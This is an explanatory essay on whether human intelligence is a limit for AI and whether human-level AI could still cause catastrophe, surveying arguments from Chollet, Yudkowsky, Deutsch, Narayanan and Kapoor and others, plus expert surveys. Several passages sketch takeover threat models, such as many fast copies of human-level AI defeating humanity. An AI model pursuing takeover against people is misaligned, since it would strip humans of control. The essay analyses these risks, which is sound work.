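# Human-level intelligence as a limit for AI, and whether AI could cause catastrophe without passing it

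## What the dispute is about

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) came to match people at every kind of intellectual work. Many expect that AI would go on to develop abilities far beyond any person's. Some skeptics make the ceiling claim, which is that human intelligence is already near the highest level any mind can reach, so no machine could be much more intelligent than the ablest people. A common reply is that even if the ceiling claim is true, AI no more intelligent than the ablest people could still cause a catastrophe, because its owners could run many copies of it and run them much faster than a person thinks.

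A person can accept the claim that human-level intelligence is a limit for AI without accepting the claim that AI could cause catastrophe without passing it, and vice versa. The first claim is about how intelligent a mind can be, and the evidence for it would come from the theory of learning and from measurements of how close people come to perfect performance. The second is about what a large number of fast, capable AIs could do to the world, which is closer to a question about armies, laboratories and software security.

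The phrase "cosmic speed limit", applied to intelligence, compares a limit on intelligence to the speed of light. An object near that speed needs ever more energy for each further gain, and no amount of energy takes it past. Walsh (2016), a computer scientist, lists the speed of light among the physical limits on any thinking machine in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Walsh saw no reason to suppose that the limit for minds is at or near human intelligence, or that it is far above it. The comparison is loose in one respect, because physicists know the exact speed of light, but intelligence has no agreed unit for stating a limit.

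Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task that a skilled person working at a computer can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A model is a file of numbers that its developers create once. Training compute is the computation they use to create it, and running compute is the computation the model uses each time it works on something. A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies start from the same file, so a company that has trained one human-level model can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas each new surgeon takes as many years to train as the first.

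### Four combinations

If AI cannot exceed human-level intelligence, and human-level AI is harmless, then AI is safe, since it would amount to a supply of very capable staff. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defends the first premise, arguing that human minds are already fairly close to an optimum. Concluding that AI is safe also requires an argument about how many AIs there would be and how fast they would work.

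Some writers accept a ceiling and still expect a catastrophe, though they usually accept it only for the sake of argument. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a catalogue of skeptics' arguments with replies, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss the objection that intelligence is only a messy bundle of task-specific rules of thumb, with no general core for a machine to perfect. They doubt it, but they assert, more than argue, that even then a machine with mastery of the human rules of thumb "is still clearly dangerous". Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that enough human-level AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them were cleverer than people.

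Karnofsky and Yampolskiy both expect that machines can far surpass human intelligence, and both think that human-level AI would already be dangerous.

The remaining view is that AI is not limited to roughly human-level intelligence and that human-level AI would not cause a catastrophe. Walsh comes closest to holding it. In 2016, Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought its effect on the economy and society might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists had predicted, if people had to do much of the programming themselves. Walsh does not fit this view perfectly because he also warned that even quite limited AI would probably change the nature of war.

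Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known pessimists, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Their case includes the claim that human-level intelligence is not a ceiling for AI, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*. Because the danger they describe begins above the human level, proof that AI cannot exceed that level would badly damage their argument but would not affect Karnofsky's.

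### What a ceiling would rule out

How much a limit at human-level intelligence would rule out depends on what superintelligence means. The oldest definition in common use comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this feedback loop, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, an intelligence explosion.

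Good did not specify how the machine would surpass people. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organized so well that the whole far outperforms any existing person or institution. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than other animals.

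The ceiling claim conflicts only with quality superintelligence. It limits how well one mind can think, but not how fast that mind runs or how many like it work at once. Chips, electricity and the pace of laboratory experiments limit speed and numbers, but nothing ties those limits to the abilities of the human brain. Someone could therefore fully accept the ceiling claim and still expect a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

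Walsh objects to putting much weight on speed because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, an example adapted from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The example counts against the hope that speed alone will improve the quality of thought, but it applies less to AI limited to human-level intelligence. Such AI would already play chess, prove theorems and write software, and running it faster would produce more of this work without any new kind of thought.

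### Ceiling and plateau

A ceiling is the highest possible level of intelligence. A plateau is a lasting halt in AI progress near some level, whether or not a higher level is possible. Progress might stop because money ran out or governments banned further work, and it might later resume.

Walsh gives an example of a machine that keeps improving while its intelligence plateaus. The machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and redesigns itself again and again, with each gain half as large as the one before. If the first redesign adds 1/2, its intelligence after many rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, a sum that approaches 2 but never passes it. The arithmetic doesn't rule out an intelligence of 3, which a different method of improvement might reach.

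Much philosophical skepticism about superintelligence is of this kind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that explosive growth would follow, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Engineers doubled the capacity of computer hardware about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold over the same period, and the doublings continued only because of enormous increases in labor and capital. Thorstad expects self-improving AI to face the same problem. But advocates of the singularity hypothesis imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, or as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes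 only modestly beyond present knowledge. Thorstad's argument could therefore be correct even if AI became much more intelligent than the ablest people.

Present-day skeptics also argue mostly about pace. The philosopher Dan Williams, who sympathizes with them, reviews their case in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026). In his reading, the strongest arguments from this group, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, show at most that superintelligence will come more slowly, and be more uneven and less powerful, than the people predicting it expect. They do not show that AI is heading in a different direction. The claim that AI cannot pass human-level intelligence is much bolder and has fewer defenders.

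Policy could also cause a plateau. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks governments could slow AI if they were frightened enough, but not stop it. In Smith's example, halving the rate of progress might delay an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037. Smith also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the steady, rapid progress already under way. If Smith is right, the dispute over explosions matters less for safety than its prominence suggests.

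### The human level as a band

In late 2026, AI's abilities are very uneven. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Williams reports that AI systems also found thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software during the year. But the same generation of models cannot do some fairly short office and laboratory tasks unsupervised. Smith cites the writers Ramez Naam and Theo Jaffee, who note that, according to figures from OpenAI, another leading developer, AI has yet to fully automate even the smaller research tasks there. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) predict that this unevenness will last, and that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, making errors few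 humans would make.

"Human level" is therefore a range. AI enters it when it matches people in its strongest fields and leaves it only when it has passed them in its weakest. The human standard is also unclear. Walsh asks whether it is average intelligence or that of the smartest person who ever lived. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any single scale of intelligence exists. One could list every kind of task, weight each one and add up the scores, but a different set of weights would be just as plausible and would rank the same minds differently.

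The claim that AI cannot exceed human-level intelligence depends on how intelligence is measured, since machines surpassed people long ago at some tasks, such as arithmetic and chess. Defenders of the claim must mean some more general ability, and must say which. Those who worry about human-level AI cannot identify a day on which the danger begins, because a system that is excellent at breaking into computers but very bad at bookkeeping might do great damage before anyone agreed to call it human-level.

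### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe can mean a range of outcomes, of which mass harm is the least severe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing such an outcome by 2030. These estimates do not amount to a forecast of mass death, because the financial threshold is far easier to reach than the death threshold. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses.

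The most severe outcomes are human extinction and takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Takeover requires AI systems that act against people, but mass harm does not, since a human group could direct the AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that AI smarter than people could design biological and computer viruses and carry out devastating cyberattacks, according to the International Business Times. Human specialists can already attempt all of these, so AI limited to human-level intelligence might still be capable of them.

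### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received replies from 2,778 researchers in October 2023, 15 percent of those who received the invitation. To get estimates that bear on the ceiling claim, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then estimated the chance that machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years of that point, and within thirty. The 282 people who answered gave median chances of 10 percent for two years and 60 percent for thirty.

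A note in the question explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Someone who firmly believed that AI could not exceed human intelligence could therefore have answered with a high number, expecting AI to become far cheaper than people. The remaining 40 percent does not measure belief in a ceiling either, because respondents who expected slow progress or a plateau would also have given lower numbers. Even so, a median of 60 percent fits poorly with the idea that most of the field regards human-level intelligence as the limit.

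These opinions had changed little. Thorstad notes that the two-year median was also 10 percent in the 2016 survey, and the thirty-year median was already 60 percent in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29 percent of respondents in 2016 thought it "likely" or "quite likely" that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The share was the same in 2023, and about half chose "unlikely" or "quite unlikely" each time. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also disagreed over whether such an explosion is possible.

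More recent polls use different questions. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, a small sample. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 3.9 percent thought human-level AI cannot be built, while 22.3 percent thought it already exists and 5.9 percent thought superintelligence does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers experts questioned in April and May 2026, who were more restrained about AI's overall importance. They gave the highest probability to AI ranking with electricity as a technology of the century, though they had raised the chance of something larger.

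AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest round of the long-running survey, with answers collected in December 2024. The median respondent put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). One in ten of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The question also did not specify how capable the AI would be, so the answers do not show which researchers fear human-level AI and which fear only what might come after it.

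## Arguments that human intelligence is close to a limit

Most of the theoretical arguments offered for the ceiling claim show at best that intelligence has a limit. The claim also requires that limit to be near the level of the most intelligent people, which is much harder to argue for.

### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

In March 2026, François Chollet made the most direct case that human intelligence is close to a limit, in a series of posts that Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion. In his view, intelligence is the ratio of the skill a learner gains to the information it is given, and this ratio has a best possible value. He therefore rejects the idea that intelligence can always increase, as height can, and that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more polishing changes very little.

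The idea goes back to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. In simplified form, one task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the useful information the system has before it starts, and experience is the useful new information it gets while practicing. Generalization difficulty measures how much the real test differs from the practice. It is zero when the simplest program that did perfectly during practice also passes the test, so a system gets no credit for repeating what it did before. The full definition averages these contributions over a chosen set of tasks and gives more weight to the more valuable ones. Under this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more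 skilled is more intelligent.

The definition implies a limit because no learner can extract more information from an example than the example contains. How much the limit matters depends on how close people are to it. A perfect learner would extract only a quarter more than a person who extracts 80 percent of the useful information in each example, but a hundred times as much as a person who extracts 1 percent. The definition doesn't establish which figure is nearer the truth, and the comparison with a nearly round ball assumes that people are already close to the limit.

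People are far better than most AI at learning from little practice. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, whereas engineers needed more than two decades to develop self-driving cars. But people could outperform present machines and still be far from the best possible. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique of Chollet's fellow skeptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that if learning has a "cosmic speed limit", there is no reason in advance to put it at the human level. The group, which expects AI to advance very fast, adds that people differ in data efficiency by orders of magnitude. That claim is loose, but if it is roughly right, most people are far from the limit, though the quickest learners may be close to it.

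Which learner is best also depends on what there is to learn. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell accepts that people learn from few examples about as efficiently as any mind could, but only on the kinds of problem their ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a handful of companions or planning a short sequence of steps with a tool. Chollet's own definition supports the general point. It measures intelligence only relative to a chosen set of tasks, so a mind could be close to the limit for one set and far from it for another.

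Chollet grants that even smart people fall a little short of the limit, and that machines will have other advantages, including greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He thinks people can get most of these from external tools. Towell replies that someone who records 500 variables in a notebook can still consider only about seven of them together, and will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered at once. He gives the example of protein folding, where a protein's shape depends on how thousands of its parts affect one another at the same time. Biologists with supercomputers failed for decades to predict these shapes reliably, until the AI program AlphaFold succeeded.

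Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is an external tool that people now use. That defense works as long as the tool does one narrow job and a person decides what to do with the result. It is weaker when the tool is an agent that can do the whole job, because the machine then has the ability whether or not a person uses it.

A limit on Chollet's ratio is also not a limit on skill, which bears more directly on danger. The 2019 paper distinguishes high skill from high intelligence, and its formula deliberately leaves out how much time, energy and computation the learning takes. A student who needs a hundred textbooks to learn what a classmate learns from one is less intelligent by this measure, but may end up knowing far more than the classmate after reading a million textbooks.

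### Chollet's 2017 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet had already argued against an intelligence explosion in 2017, on different grounds. *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* treats a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, a culture and tools. Chollet argued that people's surroundings hold them back more than their brains do, which is why those with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He also argued that improving one part of such a system only moves the bottleneck elsewhere, and that science, the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, advances at a roughly steady pace.

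Chollet expected civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI eventually. He denied only that such an AI could then build a greater one by itself. The posts of 2026 introduced the claim that there is little room above human intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). One exchange concerns the "no free lunch" theorem, the mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Chollet inferred from it that general intelligence does not exist.

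Yudkowsky answers with the example of a coin. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads at (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151 ÷ 227, or about two-thirds. If every possible sequence of flips were equally likely, the rule would be useless, because even a thousand heads in a row would not make another head more likely. But if coins have a fixed bias, the rule's estimate soon approaches it, whatever the bias is. A person is more general still. Someone who sees heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails soon notices the pattern and predicts each flip, while the rule's estimate settles at a one-in-three chance of heads.

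The theorem applies to an imaginary world without regularities, in which nothing could learn anything. In the real world, some learners handle a much wider range of problems than others, and the theorem puts no bound on how wide that range can get. This also weakens part of Towell's case. Towell is right that the theorem guarantees that people do badly at some problems, but those problems might never come up. AlphaFold is better evidence for Towell's case, because protein folding is a problem that exists in the real world.

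Chollet's argument from exceptional people is weaker. Yudkowsky points out that Albert Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann did not have brains a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. All human brains share one basic design, so the differences between them reveal little about what other designs could do. Chollet's reasoning, applied to the cleverest chimpanzees, would wrongly imply that no primate would ever walk on the Moon.

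Yudkowsky's favorite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed what people had learned over centuries. Go has exact rules, and a program can play against itself millions of times, which is not possible in most of science or politics. AlphaGo Zero therefore refutes the claim that the best human performance is always the limit, but it does not show which other fields resemble Go.

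Yudkowsky partly accepted the point about bottlenecks. He guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold. That would still be an enormous change, and he uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of assuming that something is safe because it has a limit.

### Universality

David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, argues for a limit on different grounds. His 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the brain is general-purpose in this sense, and that people are "universal explainers", able to form any explanation that any mind could form. If so, an AI could differ from a person only in speed and memory, and people could use technology to improve their own.

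This is a strong argument against the common view that superintelligent machines would be to people as people are to dogs. A dog will never learn calculus, but a person can check a proof one step at a time, even if no person could have found it. After an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, the mathematician Terence Tao began working to understand the solution, though he used AI to help.

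Deutsch's position is an unusual argument for the ceiling claim, because it implies that human understanding has no limit. It supports the claim by ruling out a higher kind of mind, such as Bostrom's quality superintelligence.

The weak point of this argument is the condition "given enough time and memory". Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, discusses the general inference, though not Deutsch's version of it, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks might come to understand human civilization. But no ant has had those resources, and most of its understanding would be in the notebooks. People also have limited lives and memories, so there may be many things they could understand in principle but never will.

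Even if Deutsch is entirely right, he concedes the advantages that matter most for human-level AI. Suppose a problem takes a million hours of thought. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years, so they would die long before finishing, even if they could understand every step. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast and never stops would do 876,000 hours of thinking a year and finish in about 14 months. If universality means that one AI can understand anything, then so can each of ten thousand copies, and they can work on ten thousand problems at once.

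### Limits of data and prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the limit comes from the world rather than the mind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and predict that it will spread slowly. Their main idea about ability is irreducible error, the error that remains in a prediction however able the predictor is. In a passage that Smith quotes, they argue that this error is high in many important fields and that people are already "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections.

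In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation with the same title as the essay, Narayanan names three kinds of limit on human ability. People are held back by limited computation in chess and by missing knowledge in medical research, while in writing the limit is intrinsic to the task. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. If he is right, a machine that computes faster would have a large advantage in a few fields and a small one in the rest.

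Irreducible error limits how much a more intelligent forecaster can outperform a less intelligent one. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning an election. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so that lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would say 70 percent and score 0.21 on average, while a less able forecaster who said 60 percent would score 0.22. Even a superintelligence could improve on the less able forecaster's score by only about 5 percent, because the rest of the error is irreducible.

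But this example depends heavily on what counts as "everything anyone could find out." A pollster who has interviewed a thousand voters faces more uncertainty than someone who could somehow interview all of them. Some of the uncertainty that looks irreducible to one forecaster is only missing information, which a machine may be able to get. The AI Futures Project notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently a system would have to learn to extract useful knowledge of society from them. People cannot read that much, so human performance is weak evidence of how much could be learned from the data.

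Smith, who thinks AI is already smarter than people in many ways, uses an everyday example to argue for low limits. Smith writes that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when talking about where to eat lunch. Perhaps people are already about as good at such judgments as the available information allows, and even an infinitely powerful model could not extract information that its data do not contain.

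Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, describes knowledge as a sparse set of facts, with reasoning filling the gaps between them. In coding, mathematics and most administrative work, the gaps can be filled predictably from the known facts and answers are easy to check, so better reasoning gets very far. In Sosin's view, most of what matters is the behavior of complex systems, where good reasoning from a few facts soon goes wrong, and a smarter reasoner does not produce new facts.

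Sosin's last point is true of a mind that only thinks. Scientists get new facts by deciding what to measure, and a more intelligent scientist would choose more informative experiments. Many experiments take a fixed amount of time, but that limits how fast knowledge grows, not how intelligent a mind can be.

Chaos is a firmer kind of limit. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences in the present state quickly grow into large ones. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every 1.5 days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some fixed size. Making the initial measurements 1,000 times more precise would then extend the useful forecast by only about 15 days, because ten doublings take 15 days and multiply the error by 1,024. Making them a million times more precise would extend it by only about 30 days.

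In a chaotic system, making the initial measurement k times more precise extends the forecast by the time the error takes to double, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of k. Each further extension of the same length requires multiplying the precision by the same factor again. In this respect, chaos is closer to a physical limit like the speed of light than anything else in the dispute. Intelligence helps until the forecaster has a good model of the system, and after that only better measurement extends the forecast.

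The online inquiry *The Power of Intelligence* applies this kind of reasoning to people. It starts from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of a mind so vast that nothing would be uncertain to it, and concludes that some abilities have limits, including the ability to predict what a human brain will do. If so, a superintelligence could not foresee a person's every move or rely on a plan with a thousand steps that each depend on someone's exact response.

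An AI would not have to predict a chaotic system far ahead to control it. A driver cannot predict the bumps in a road a mile ahead, but can correct the steering when they come. Gwern cites a remark usually attributed to von Neumann, from a lecture on the weather in about 1950, that people would predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Chaos even helps a controller somewhat, because small pushes at the right moment can have large effects. Acting well under uncertainty takes frequent observation and quick correction, and a fast machine would be good at both.

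Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a study showing that prediction markets beat simple statistical models only narrowly, thinks forecasting in general is like forecasting the weather. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday), he expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting in the next couple of years. The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten), he gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

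Reeves nevertheless rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's wider conclusion that people are near the limit at most things and that chess is an exception. Reeves believes that forecasting is the exception, and that AI will eventually become far better than people at most things, as is already happening in mathematics and programming. Nobody can be better than anyone else at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck, so a machine's failure to beat people at it would not be reassuring.

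Some of the most dangerous fields have low irreducible error. A computer program, for example, usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, and an attacker who finds a flaw can test it at once. By Sosin's own account, reasoning gets close to "godlike" results in coding. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections, that doesn't make AI any less able to break into computers.

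### Computational complexity

Some problems become much harder as they grow. The traveling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different routes, and twenty allow about 60 million billion. If a computer that checks every route became a thousand times faster, it still couldn't handle three more cities in the same time. If most of the problems that matter are like this, a far more powerful mind would solve only slightly larger ones than people do.

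Ramez Naam applied the argument to the design of minds. Suppose the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could handle twice the difficulty, so it could design a successor only about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI that designed it, and the feedback loop would die out.

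Gwern answers that such an AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort. Naam's model also assumes a fixed amount of computation. If each improvement takes more computation than the last, a developer can buy more chips, at least for a while.

The larger weakness is that complexity theory mostly describes exact answers in the worst case. Real problems are often easier, and approximate answers are usually good enough. Researchers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. A company planning deliveries would gain almost nothing by closing that gap.

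Nearly perfect answers are within reach on many hard problems, but small differences in skill can still decide the outcome when rivals compete. A shipping firm with a profit margin of only a few percent gains a lot by removing the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes. A chess program that wins 94 percent of single games against the best human would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

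Gwern adds an example from biology to show that one species can dominate the others even if returns to brainpower diminish steeply. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, and each added neuron probably brought a smaller gain than the one before. Yet humans have remade much of the planet and driven many species to extinction.

Walsh makes the most careful version of the complexity argument. He accepts that AI mostly relies on rules of thumb that work well in practice, but notes that these have limits too. Some problems are hard to solve even approximately, and others are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case however long it runs. A superintelligence would fail at these problems, but so do people, because the same theorems apply to brains and electronic computers. In a passage Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that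 robots trying to defeat humanity would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not efficient solutions to every hard problem.

### Many kinds of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks the question is confused. According to the magazine *The New Atlantis*, his main claims include that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence is not a single dimension. He also claims that people do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs will not either. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They would rather ask about power, the ability to change one's environment.

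Kelly is right that people can't always rank two minds, since the ranking can depend on the weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss. But if one mind is better at every task on the list, its total is higher under every weighting. If it is better at nearly every task and slightly worse at a few, only someone who gives those few enormous weight will rank it lower.

The AI Futures Project argues that levels of intelligence can sometimes be compared even though intelligence has many dimensions. It cites *On The Impossibility Of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses similar arguments to conclude that no machine could be larger than a person. Size also has many dimensions, since a snake can be 40 feet long and 6 inches wide, and it is unclear how weight should count when judging the size of a hot air balloon. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.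 Similarly, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

Trade-offs between mental abilities also support Kelly's view. Towell suggests that people's small working memory forces them to simplify, and that simplifying is how they arrive at general ideas. If so, a mind that could hold 500 things at once might be worse at seeing what they have in common. Perhaps every gain in one kind of thinking brings a loss in another, and no single design can be best at all of them.

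Trade-offs of this sort would limit any one design, but a developer could build one model that is good at holding many details and another that is good at abstraction, and have them work together, as people with different talents already do. It would also be strange if the human brain happened to strike the best balance on every trade-off, since it had to suit a body that eats, moves and gives birth.

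### Where a limit would lie

Walsh's 2016 essay makes the most modest argument, that intelligence may have a limit that emerges from complexity and that nobody could deduce from physics. Walsh mentions some physical limits first: the speed of light is one, and nobody can know both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly, or predict when a particular atom will decay. Limits can also emerge from complexity. For example, average group size rises with brain size across primate species, which suggests that a person can maintain between about 100 and 250 stable relationships.

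Walsh does not say whether such a limit is near human intelligence or far above it, but he expects the physical limits on electronic machines to be much higher than the biological and chemical limits on brains. He also warns against treating human intelligence as a special point, which he compares to believing that the Sun goes around the Earth. He is addressing people who expect an intelligence explosion as soon as AI passes the human level, but the warning applies equally to anyone who puts the limit at that level.

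Evolution provides a little evidence that human intelligence is not close to a limit. Yudkowsky reasons that because brains kept growing over the last few million years of human ancestry, despite the disadvantages of a larger brain, each increase must have been a net advantage. He concludes that the benefit of extra brain was increasing over that period, which would be unexpected in a species close to a limit. The evidence is indirect, since larger brains might have helped people get along in groups without making them better at science.

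Physics, chaos and complexity theory give good reasons to believe in some limit, but none shows that a general limit lies near human intelligence. Deutsch's argument rules out a higher kind of mind but doesn't limit how fast minds can be or how many there can be, and Kelly shows only that minds can be hard to compare. Chollet's 2026 posts do place the limit near human intelligence, but they rest on an assumption about how efficiently people learn. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case for a limit close to human performance, but it applies only to individual fields where chance or missing information accounts for most of the error. Finding out how many fields are like this requires measurement.

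## How human ability compares with measured limits

If even one machine does much better than the best people in a field, people are not at the limit in that field. It is harder to show that people are at the limit, because when the best machines only equal the best people, both may have reached it, or the machines may be about to overtake people.

### The brain

An adult's brain runs on about 20 watts, no more than a dim light bulb. It makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa et al., 2014) estimated that the brain's share peaks in early childhood, at 43 percent of the body's daily energy needs. The body grows most slowly at about the same age, probably because the brain is using energy that growth would need.

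Nerve signals are much slower than signals between computer chips, which travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 120 meters per second, and thin fibers without an insulating sheath carry them at only about 1 meter per second. Thicker fibers would be faster, but they would take up more room, and signals have farther to travel in a larger brain.

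Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Human babies are born with brains less than a third of adult size. Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) argue in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* that the mother's energy supply limits pregnancy more than the width of her pelvis does. Under either explanation, a larger brain at birth would put more strain on the mother.

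The food that large brains need and the danger they add to childbirth may explain why human brains stopped growing. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, found that people 300,000 years ago already had brains as large as those of people today, though differently shaped. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that growing brains were a sign of growing benefits, since the growth he describes ended long ago. But a larger brain might still have made people cleverer, just not by enough to outweigh the extra food and danger.

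Some trade-offs are within thinking itself. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, the psychologists Hills and Hertwig (2011) argue that having more of a mental ability is often worse. Stimulants such as Ritalin tend to help people who concentrate badly, but can make people who already concentrate well perform worse. A person who forgot nothing would also keep every painful memory.

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg asked why evolution has not already made a change to the brain if that change would be an improvement. They gave three kinds of answer. The trade-offs may have changed, since food is now plentiful in much of the world and surgeons can deliver babies with large heads. Evolution may also favor traits other than the ones people value. For example, Kong and colleagues (2017) found in a study of 109,120 Icelanders that people with more of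 the gene variants associated with longer education had fewer children. Finally, evolution can't redesign an organ from scratch, because every intermediate version has to work well enough for its owner to survive.

The strongest argument that the brain is nevertheless near a limit concerns energy. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain does nearly as much computation as physics allows for its power, because so much of the energy goes into moving signals. Some physicists dispute his figure for the minimum energy needed to move them. Present chips are not clearly more efficient than the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, guessed that 10^15 simple operations per second would probably be enough to match a brain. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about that many and draws 700 watts, 35 times as much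 as a brain, although nobody knows whether the operations are comparable.

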